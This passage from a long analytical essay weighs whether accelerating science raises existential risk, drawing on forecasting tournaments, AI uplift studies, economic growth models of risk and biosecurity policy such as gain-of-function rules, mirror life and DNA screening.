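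People who value the future far more would want to slow down in either case. Clancy points out that even a one in a trillion chance of settling the galaxy could make the future worth a million years, and then even the tiny risk that superforecasters estimate would be too large. He thinks it may be reasonable to give the distant future less weight because we know so little about it. But only a large discount would settle the question. A discount of 1.4 per cent a year would make the future worth about 95 years, while a discount of 0.05 per cent would make it worth about 19,000.

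### Whose forecasts are better?

Clancy thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be right. Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers, and so presumably understood the opposing arguments, tended to expect less danger. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this task gave a 0.4 per cent chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, compared with 7 per cent for the worst fifth.

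He also suspects that the experts are pessimistic about risks in general. The third of participants who worried most about AI gave a 0.14 per cent chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid strike would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the third who worried least gave 0.01 per cent. In an earlier study, biosecurity experts' middle estimates added up to 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but there was apparently only one.

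This evidence is thin, and later results have weakened it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions resolved by 2025, and that accuracy had no clear relation to people's views on long-run risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did. If AI makes dangerous viruses easier to produce, people who expected slow AI progress probably underestimated the risk of engineered pandemics.

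The experts' forecasts are no more reliable. Bridget Williams, who wrote *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* with the institute, reports that only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that worry about extinction. They also asked about extinction by pathogens in separate surveys rather than in the main tournament, because they feared that discussing it would spread dangerous ideas. Only seven of the biological experts answered the last survey, so the 140-fold gap depends on the median of their answers.

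People also find very small probabilities hard to express. A reader of an announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute noticed that in the Institute's survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage. Participants in the tournament were more used to thinking about such numbers, but nobody knows how much the wording affected their estimates.

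### Clancy's case for speed

Clancy gives the superforecasters a three in four chance of being right. If the experts are right instead, he sees an even chance that slower science could no longer help, because biologists may already have published the dangerous knowledge and AI may make it usable. He also sees an even chance that faster science would reduce the danger by producing defences sooner. That leaves

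*25% × 50% × 50% = 6.25%*

as the chance that the risk of extinction makes faster science a mistake.

Clancy bases his hope for defences on how researchers responded to past threats. American spending on infectious disease rose sharply after AIDS appeared, and again in the 2000s when the government feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, about one in 20 new scientific papers concerned COVID-19. The biosecurity experts in the tournament also seem to have expected the danger to fall. By his calculation, they put the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic at 0.41 per cent between 2030 and 2050 and 0.13 per cent afterwards. If science both starts and ends the time of perils, faster science could shorten it. Some economists have studied this possibility with growth models of existential risk.

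A 6 per cent chance of a huge loss can outweigh a 94 per cent chance of a modest gain. Clancy acknowledges this but does not calculate whether it does here, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience. Using the gains and losses above, and assuming that faster science has no effect on extinction in the other 94 per cent of cases, its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit once the future is worth more than about 2,000 years. That threshold would be higher if faster science sometimes prevented extinction, as he thinks it might.

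One reader objected that multiplying several moderate probabilities gives a small number whether or not the danger is small. If Clancy's three figures were 50, 70 and 70 per cent, which aren't extreme, the result would be 25 per cent, and the limit would fall to about 500 years. The reader added that the calculation leaves out the possibility that the danger is worse than the experts believe. And if the danger came all at once, people would be no safer for reaching it sooner. These are good reasons not to rely on the 6 per cent, though they don't show that the true figure is high.

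Clancy advises pursuing speed and safety in parallel. He compares this to a government that cuts taxes to encourage growth and separately subsidises renewable energy. He thinks a donor considering a reform that would speed up science can usually ignore its effect on engineered pandemics, but should also pay for work that makes them less likely. This is sensible as long as both things happen, but a donor who funds only speed and assumes somebody else will fund safety is following only half of the advice.

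Another objection is that some areas of science could be accelerated without the others. A reader suggested holding back the most advanced AI and *gain-of-function* research, which gives pathogens new abilities, and accelerating everything else. This looks attractive in the model. If 1 per cent of research leads to all of the danger and only 1 per cent of the benefits, the break-even for that research would be about 0.0015 per cent, or 120,000 deaths a year. Even the superforecasters expect more than that. Clancy agrees that gain-of-function research may be an exception to his advice. But he also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to "separate the lions from the lambs".

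### How AI changes the forecasts

Newer surveys have focused on AI, which could help people misuse published biology. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

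The figure of 0.3 per cent suggests that the tournament's biosecurity experts were too pessimistic. Their answers implied a yearly risk of 0.18 per cent, in the years before 2030, of an engineered pandemic that kills 80 million people. If both figures were right, more than half of all human-caused epidemics with over 100,000 deaths would kill at least 80 million.

The jump to 1.5 per cent may also be too pessimistic. After o3 had passed the virology test, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters about the same kind of epidemic, and their median estimate was still 0.3 per cent. The forecasters were also asked to predict the result of an experiment in which Active Site, a non-profit, had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some novices had only the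 internet, and others also had AI models.

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three tasks with the internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Finished all three tasks with the internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

Virologists overestimated the novices most, and superforecasters came closest. After hearing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk for 2028 to 0.2 per cent. But the percentages represent about five people in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out that AI doubled the success rate. The trial also used models from the summer of 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

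Small probabilities of this kind can still mean many deaths. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines past cases with expert judgement to estimate the danger from lone attackers, leaving out states and organised groups. If AI enabled another 10 per cent of science graduates to make a dangerous virus, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent. That would add about 12,000 deaths a year on average, a thousandth of Clancy's break-even figure. But slower university research would prevent few of these deaths, because the extra danger comes from AI.

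Surveys about larger disasters do not give separate figures for biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that AI leads to the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if it advances rapidly, and a 2 per cent chance if it advances slowly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. For the top-ranked category, which includes help with chemical and biological weapons, the chance exceeds 20 per cent if nobody tries to reduce it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But a catastrophe in the *Prioritization* study can mean $100 billion of damage with no deaths, and the category also covers cyberattacks, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk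 of pandemics.

None of these surveys shows what biologists in general think. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* points out that the institute invited about 1,500 experts to its 2025 survey, warned them it would take five to 15 hours, and got 46 complete replies. Those who answered may well have been unusually worried. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (Sabra, Friess and colleagues, 2026) had a better response, with 13 of 25 experienced biosecurity experts taking part. They were seriously concerned about engineered pathogens and slightly more concerned about natural ones, but 13 people are too few to settle the matter.

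Forecasts also depend on whether anyone wants to start an epidemic. Many participants in the 2022 tournament doubted it, because an attacker cannot control whom a disease infects. There is now some evidence of interest. Kaelber (2026) reports in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the AI company Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases do not show that the users planned an attack or could have carried one out.

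Refusing all such help would also hinder vaccine development, since information that AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon, as a Google DeepMind researcher observes in Chivers (2026), *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*. After scientists used AI to produce new viruses, Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, called for several layers of defence before the technology matures. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus, the experts in the 2025 survey put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25 per cent. They thought two layers of defence would lower it to 0.4 per cent, with AI companies making their safeguards harder to evade and the law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Vaccine research could continue at full speed with both measures in place.

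## Does faster progress raise or lower the chance of existential catastrophe?

Clancy's conclusion about faster science depends on how much the future is worth. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who proposed differential technological development, tried to estimate this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than 10 trillion possible lives. If people could also live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

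Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, should care more about lowering the risk of extinction than about advancing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically speed up or delay technology by only years or decades. If the settled future would last a billion years, a ten-year delay loses a hundred-millionth of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it on average, so it would be worth a delay of up to 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

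The number of people affects both sides of the comparison equally, so the result doesn't depend on Bostrom's guesses about stars and simulations. The comparison makes safety the priority for anyone who values the distant future this highly, but it doesn't show that slower technology is safer.

### Time spent in danger

A *state risk* builds up for as long as a situation lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year for it to happen. A *transition risk* comes from the change to a new situation, and making the change more slowly may or may not make it safer.

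Natural pandemics are a state risk, and so is Clancy's time of perils, since somebody might release an engineered virus in any year. A gain-of-function experiment carries a transition risk because the virus may escape from the laboratory, and publishing the method then adds to the state risk. EA Forum associates state risks with nature and transition risks with human activity, and concludes that most existential risk comes from transitions. Engineered viruses don't fit that division well, because people could keep making them year after year.

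The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with state risk alone. In their simplest model, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Total hazard is the yearly risk at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all the levels:

*X = ∫ δ(A) × (dt/dA) dA*

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level, and dt/dA is the time technology takes to advance by one unit. The chance that humanity never suffers a catastrophe is e^(−X). Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level, so it lowers X.

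Suppose the world has to pass through three levels of technology before it becomes safe.

| Technology level | Risk per year | Hazard from 50 years there | Hazard from 25 years there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Middle | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Late | 0.2% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chance of survival | | 67% | 82% |

Doubling the speed raises the long-run chance of survival from 67 to 82 per cent, but it makes the change more dangerous for the people who live through it. After 50 years, the fast world has an 86 per cent chance of having survived, against 95 per cent for the slow world, which is only just leaving the early level. The slow world stays ahead until year 80. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in conference slides that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow down, although people usually defend slower technology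 for the sake of the distant future.

Permanently stopping technological progress is the worst choice in this model. If technology stayed at the early level, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 years, a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century again, and if this happened enough times, it would presumably end in catastrophe.

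A temporary pause is different because people can use the time to develop defences. Fifty extra years at the early level would add 0.05 to the total hazard, which would be worthwhile if those defences cut the middle level's risk from 0.5 per cent a year to below 0.4. A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests continuing to grow at the same rate and spending more on safety instead. In the example, halving the middle level's risk without changing the pace would raise the chance of survival to 76 per cent.

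### Do richer societies buy more safety?

Speed helps much less if the world never becomes safe. If the late level lasted for ever, its risk of 0.2 per cent a year would eventually lead to catastrophe at either pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on the danger falling, and they give rising wealth as a reason to expect that. As people get richer, another pound of spending adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they will give up more income for safety. Existential risk could then rise at first and fall later, as some kinds of pollution have, a pattern economists call a *Kuznets curve*. The prospect of faster growth also makes the future more valuable, which is a reason to be more careful now.

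In their model, this makes long-term survival possible only if an extra pound is worth less than half as much to someone who is twice as rich. Otherwise, people keep accepting too much danger and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the extra pound is worth about a third as much, in line with economists' central estimates.

The model's illustrative example starts with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which rises until about 2050 and then falls. Humanity's chance of survival from now on is then about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year jump in progress raises it by 0.7 percentage points. Several of the numbers were chosen to make the pattern clear, so the 65 per cent isn't a forecast. A gain of 0.7 points would be enormous by Bostrom's arithmetic, but it would disappear if the jump itself had a 1.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

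In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy judges the data to be consistent with the general idea that richer societies give more weight to safety. The evidence is better for ordinary safety than for weapons. In a forum discussion of an early draft titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that fear of being conquered can drive a country to develop dangerous technology however rich its people are. The Soviet Union, for example, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge later work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in which they argue that governments spend far too little on preventing existential catastrophes.

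The philosopher David Thorstad had a different objection to the 2020 version, according to the *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*. He argued that it tied danger to consumption, when the most worrying dangers probably come from technology. The 2024 version addresses this objection by making risk depend directly on technology, but it still assumes that a society can always lower its risk by spending all of its extra income on safety. That assumption would fail if a home laboratory could one day make viruses that no amount of monitoring or vaccine development could stop.

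### Danger from haste

The example can also include a transition risk. At some point researchers have to take a step that could end in catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if they work slowly and 30 per cent if they hurry and cut corners.

| Pace | Survival with state risk only | Transition risk | Survival with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 67% | 10% | 60% |
| Fast | 82% | 30% | 57% |

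An accelerationist may think mainly about state risk, such as the next natural pandemic, or people who could already misuse published biology while the world waits for better vaccines. An advocate of precaution may think mainly about transition risk, such as an accident in an overworked laboratory. Both can be right about the risk they have in mind, but they talk past each other because the safer pace depends on both risks. In this example, the fast pace is safer only if haste raises the transition risk to less than 26 per cent. The two sides seldom estimate how much danger haste adds, though they would have to do so to know which pace is safer.

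In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, yearly transition risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed halves the time each step takes, so the step's total hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). Speed makes no difference if each experiment is equally dangerous whenever someone runs it (ζ = 1), but it adds risk if experiments are more dangerous when many run at once (ζ > 1). The jump from 10 to 30 per cent corresponds to a ζ of about 2.8, which is a strong assumption about how much risk haste adds.

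Good policy can offset some of the risk from faster research. Monitoring sewage for new diseases costs about the same whether it guards against accidents at one laboratory or at ten, so faster research can make monitoring better value. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their model exaggerates the savings from shared precautions. They consider the overall effect of acceleration on transition risk ambiguous, and think there are probably other plausible models in which good policy would not make acceleration safer.

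Acceleration can also raise risk without any transition, if it speeds up dangerous technologies but not protective ones. Suppose the world reaches the middle level of risk after 25 years instead of 50, but the defences that end that level still arrive in year 100, and the late level still lasts 50 years. The world then spends 75 years at a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, and its chance of survival falls from 67 to 61 per cent. Clancy's time of perils works in much the same way, because faster science brings forward its start but not its end. This is the main reason faster progress raises risk in his model but lowers it in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's.

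Their remaining condition is bad policy. If governments neglect safety badly enough and for long enough, growth may add more danger than wealth removes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn against reading their paper as a case against regulation, since in their model growth reduces risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They mention Andreessen as someone who may think dangerous technology should never be heavily restricted.

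In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of progress is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business website, this rate is always above zero if there is any state risk, but may have an upper limit if faster experimentation is more dangerous. In the example, if transition risk follows the same power rule, the safest rate is about a third faster than the slow one and gives a 62 per cent chance of survival. The safest rate could be above zero and still be lower than the present one, so the paper doesn't support 2PM's reading that civilisation should direct progress but never slow it.

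### Is it better to arrive sooner?

Faster progress might be good even if it did nothing for safety, because people would have better lives sooner. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord finds that the effect of moving every kind of progress forward by a year depends on how humanity ends. Suppose a year of life for all of humanity is worth 1 unit now and will be worth 10 in humanity's last year.

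| What ends humanity | Effect of moving a year ahead | Change in total value |
|---|---|---|
| An outside event on a fixed date, such as the sun burning out | Lose a year worth 1, gain a year worth 10 | +9 |
| Something progress leads to, such as a deadly invention | Lose a year worth 1 | −1 |

If progress brings forward the end of humanity, people reach the good years sooner but get no more of them. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. He objects that historians and economists who praise progress rarely discuss what will end humanity, although their conclusion depends on it. He does not argue that progress is bad.

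The value of avoiding extinction grows with the length of humanity's future, but the value of making progress sooner does not, even if humanity's end date is fixed. Ord estimates in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that if humanity could last a million years, advancing progress by one year would be worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving near-term dangers. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

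Ord mentions an exception that connects his work to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. Moving a year ahead may let people skip the risk they would have faced in that year. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year and a million-year future is at stake, skipping it is worth about 1,000 years of life at today's standard, far more than the one year lost. This applies to state risks but not to transition risks, because people still have to take the dangerous step however fast they move.

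Ord's argument is about progress as a whole. It gives no reason to delay a malaria vaccine, because approving the vaccine a year sooner would save children without bringing the end of humanity any closer. It is a better reply to the claim that speeding up all of science must be good for the distant future because past progress has been good.

### People alive now

Bostrom's and Ord's calculations give great weight to people who may never exist. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, usually those already alive. On this view, extinction does not harm the people who would otherwise have been born later. Someone who holds it can object that patients today should not die waiting for a cure so that possible people have a better chance of being born.

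In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom accepts that a person-affecting view changes the result. Extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each living person, which he considers comparable to disasters such as poverty, hunger and disease. Suppose that moving medicine ahead by a year gave every living person another 0.2 years of life, or about ten weeks. On a person-affecting view, that would justify an added risk of immediate extinction of up to 0.5 per cent, since 0.5 per cent of 40 years is 0.2 years. On Bostrom's utilitarian calculation, the limit for a year's progress is about one in a billion.

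According to Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, the economist Chad Jones similarly concluded that even infinite wealth from AI might not justify risking extinction, but that longer lives could justify more risk because they directly offset the deaths extinction would cause.

Suppose someone in the three-level example has 40 years left to live. With state risk only, the fast pace lowers their life expectancy by about five months, because the middle level arrives sooner. Twice as much medical progress would probably add more than that. But if the dangerous transition comes 20 years from now at either pace, the fast pace also adds 20 percentage points to the chance of losing 20 years, which lowers life expectancy by another four years. It is much less clear that faster medicine would make up for that.

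The balance also changes if some people alive today could live long enough to benefit from very advanced technology. In 2003, Bostrom thought it would be unwise to put the chance of this below 1 per cent. For a person-affecting utilitarian, this possibility makes extinction much worse, but also makes it much worse for people to die of old age before the technology arrives. Bostrom concluded that such a utilitarian should give more weight to speed and balance the two dangers. He returned to this problem in a 2026 paper about AI.

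The person-affecting view has an awkward consequence because almost any large policy affects when people meet and have children, and so changes who is born. Suppose doctors and farmers overuse antibiotics until none work. Patients born in 2150 will suffer, but most would never have existed under tighter rules, so on a strict person-affecting view the overuse has not made them worse off. On a more moderate view, the suffering of whoever will exist counts, but there is no benefit in creating extra happy people. This gives people a reason to protect the patients of 2150 without letting trillions of possible lives outweigh the living. Its supporters then have to explain why a future person's suffering counts against creating them while their happiness doesn't count in favour.

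## Can protective biotechnology be sped up without the dangerous kind?

Most models of whether faster progress is safer assume that all technology advances at the same speed. But in the example with three levels of technology, the chance of survival fell when dangerous technology arrived sooner and the defences against it did not. That chance should rise if the defences arrive first. In 2002, Bostrom proposed deliberately developing defences first, in the paper that introduced differential technological development.

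Bostrom was pessimistic about bans. He thought that if a technology could make a lot of money and needed neither rare materials nor large factories, somebody would probably develop it whatever the law said. But governments and funders can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom asks for faster research into vaccines, drugs against viruses and bacteria, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and for biological weapons to come as late as possible. Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. A ban that doesn't stop everyone can still be useful, just as most people are better off with a lock on their door even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

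In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. Their model was clean energy, where governments paid for solar power long before it could compete with coal. They published the final version, which makes much the same proposal, in a journal in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

Buterin's d/acc, which he proposed in 2023, adds the condition that defences must not need a central authority to watch everyone, since the authority may itself become the danger. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote had included surveillance, because it would help to enforce the rules. In his 2025 review, *d/acc*, Buterin says the most compelling criticism came from people worried about AI, who argued that defences may not be ready in time unless somebody also slows the threat. The same could be true of defences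 against engineered viruses.

A looser version of selective acceleration would speed up whole fields, such as ageing research, medicine, clean energy and space technology. Its supporters doubt that anyone can plan for the distant future when AI and gene editing may soon change what people are like, and they expect global agreements on dangerous technology to fail. These fields could help many people, but they are too broad to sort by risk, since medicine, for example, includes both vaccine development and experiments that make viruses able to escape vaccines.

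### How one technology makes another safer

Anders Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which builds on his work with Sandbrink, describes three ways one technology can lower the risk from another.

| Type | How it lowers the risk | Everyday example | Example in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the risky technology itself | Capturing the carbon from a power station | Building a weak point into a virus before studying it |
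| Defensive technology | Leaves the risky technology alone and reduces the harm | Airbags | Vaccines, cleaner indoor air |
| Substitute technology | Gives the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of coal | Vaccines for wild animals that do not spread by themselves, in place of ones that do |

Sandberg expects more from speeding up protective work than from restraining dangerous work, partly because restraint fails if even one laboratory misjudges the risk, while a defensive project needs only one willing funder. Suppose 20 laboratories could each run a dangerous experiment, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 64 per cent. If ten funders could each pay for a good defensive project, and each has only a 30 per cent chance of seeing its value, the chance that at least one pays is 97 per cent.

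Grants are the simplest way to speed up protective biotechnology, but they pay for work even if it fails, whereas prizes and purchase commitments pay only for results. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which gave companies a reason to build factories for customers who could not pay much.

Liability discourages dangerous work by making people pay for the harm they cause. Buterin favors it for AI because a general rule about harm goes out of date more slowly than a rule about a particular technology, though he admits it doesn't restrain armies. Liability is also weak against catastrophes. A laboratory worth $100 million that starts a pandemic costing $1 trillion can pay for only one ten-thousandth of the damage, so it has far too little reason to be careful unless the law also makes it buy insurance.

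Publication rules are meant to keep a dangerous method from spreading after somebody has found it. In 2011 two teams each made a bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first asked them to leave the details out of their papers, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. By then the researchers had done the work and many people had seen the results.

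Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce the ban. Bans on human cloning have held mainly because few people want it, while bans on recreational drugs have not held because people want the drugs and can make them cheaply in secret. But he notes that drug laws sharply reduced scientific research on the drugs. Scientists work in the open and need money and reputations, so a government can stop research more easily than it can stop a technology that criminals already use.

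### Candidates for speed

Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps remove or kill germs in indoor air. They work on any airborne germ, including unidentified ones, and they would be almost useless to an attacker. In the early 1940s, children in Philadelphia classrooms with ultraviolet lamps were about a quarter as likely to catch measles as children in classrooms without them. Later school trials were less successful, probably because children also infected one another on buses and at home. A trial in four Australian nursing homes, published in 2025, found about 9 per cent fewer respiratory infections in areas with lamps, which could be due to chance.

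Even a partial reduction in transmission can matter, because the reductions from different measures multiply. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others. If cleaner air cuts transmission by 40 per cent, the number falls to 1.5 and the epidemic still grows. If people who test positive also stay at home, and this cuts the remaining transmission by 40 per cent, the number falls to 0.9 and the epidemic shrinks. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends this way, with air filters, pocket virus detectors and masks, before most people have been vaccinated. The evidence from nursing homes does not come close to supporting the 40 per cent cut assumed here for cleaner air, so air disinfection needs larger trials before governments rely on it.

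Early detection saves lives by letting the response begin while fewer people are infected. If infections double every three days, an alert nine days sooner means an eighth as many people are infected when the response begins. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone was known to be paralysed, and health officials offered young children another dose of vaccine. Those scientists were looking for polio, but to detect a virus that nobody expects, laboratories have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, and very little of the material in sewage comes from viruses that infect people.

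A broad vaccine would protect against a whole family of viruses, so doctors could give it before anyone knew which member would cause the next pandemic. It is less purely protective than an air filter. Nielsen thinks vaccines are defensive on balance, but he points out that a country could vaccinate its own people and then release the disease. Developers may also want to know whether a virus could mutate to escape the vaccine, which they could find out by making the mutant.

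Companies will probably underinvest in all three. An office owner who installs filters pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to people outside the office whom the workers would otherwise have infected. This is a strong argument for public funding, which doesn't require officials to forbid anything. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deterrence by Resilience* that a country able to detect, trace and recover from an attack also gives attackers less reason to try.

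### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Supporters of gain-of-function research hope to learn which mutations health officials should watch for and whether existing drugs would still work against them. Critics fear accidents and misuse of the published results. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave his officials 120 days to write a permanent policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the officials to have missed that deadline, as they did.

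According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the policy came out on 28 July 2026, nearly 11 months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, including making a germ more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct germ. Research with a substantial risk of any of these is *dangerous* gain-of-function if it could also seriously harm society, and federal agencies may not fund it. If such an outcome is possible but the risk isn't substantial, an independent panel reviews the project, normally within 90 days.

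Earlier American policies relied partly on lists of named pathogens, which miss anything new. The 2026 test is more flexible but depends more on judgement. For example, adapting a human virus to mice to test a drug changes which species the virus infects, and the scientist applying for the grant makes the first decision about whether that could seriously harm society. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists declare harmless. After a false declaration, the scientist or institution can lose federal funding for up to five years.

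The ban covers only federally funded work. Research institutions with federal grants must report similar work that they do with other money, but stopping private research would take a new law. A Senate bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* would create a board to review risky research, but it too concerns federal funding. Sandberg cites embryo research as a warning, because private donors and state governments took over much of the work after Congress stopped federal funding in 1996 for research that destroys human embryos.

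Safe research has also been slow to resume under the policy. The 2025 suspension stays in force for borderline projects until agencies have issued their rules and the review system exists. The agencies have until mid-January 2027, so a vaccine project caught by the suspension could wait 20 months even though no one has judged it dangerous. The policy allows a 30-day review in emergencies and exempts the development of essential medical products, but a scientist at an early stage may not be able to show that the work will lead to a product.

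### Mirror life

Many molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Proteins in living things consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and the sugar in DNA is right-handed. A *mirror bacterium* would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and estimates of how long it will be before anyone might be able to range from about 10 to 30 years.

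In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria (CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* recounts the warning and the international response). Immune systems recognise many germs by the shapes of their molecules and may not recognise the reversed shapes. Mirror bacteria could therefore infect people, animals and plants without triggering much of the usual defence. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, so the bacteria might spread through soil and water with little to stop them.

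It is less certain that mirror bacteria would find enough food, because they could not easily digest most natural sugars and proteins. But they could use some nutrients that have no handedness, and according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the lack of predators might let their populations grow even where suitable food is scarce. Someone could also engineer them to eat ordinary nutrients. The warning about mirror life is more persuasive because some of the scientists who signed it gave up their own work towards creating it. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who signed the warning, told AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, that an escape could devastate the whole world.

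The case for restraint is about as strong for mirror life as for anything in biology. The harm would spread and could be impossible to reverse, as in Taleb's definition of ruin, and stopping now would deprive patients of very little. Single mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can build them without a living mirror organism. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) distinguishes the molecules from the organisms and says that the molecules are not a focus of concern, though they may carry some risk.

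The hard question is how far research should go from mirror molecules towards mirror organisms. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome could make large mirror proteins far more cheaply than chemists can, but it would also bring researchers much closer to a mirror cell, and WHO reports that some scientists regard it as a red line. Banning mirror ribosomes would hinder drug development, whereas banning only whole mirror organisms would barely affect it. The National Academies in the United States held a workshop on how to govern these intermediate steps.

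Several bodies have already acted against mirror life. Under the July 2026 American policy, making a mirror organism counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on mirror cells, and the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror organisms, as ECOticias reports. These steps matter because the early research depended on public funders in the United States, China and Europe, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), but none of them would bind a privately funded laboratory. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found that preventing mirror life was proving harder than readers might expect, although nearly everyone agrees on the aim. Defences are also beginning to appear. In November, Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror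 Life' Could End Humanity*, reported a possible way to detect mirror life.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories buy custom DNA from companies or print it on benchtop machines. Companies can screen each order by comparing it with the genes of dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is, and can refuse suspicious orders. This screening is a safety technology in Sandberg's sense because it changes how people get DNA but lets almost all research continue.

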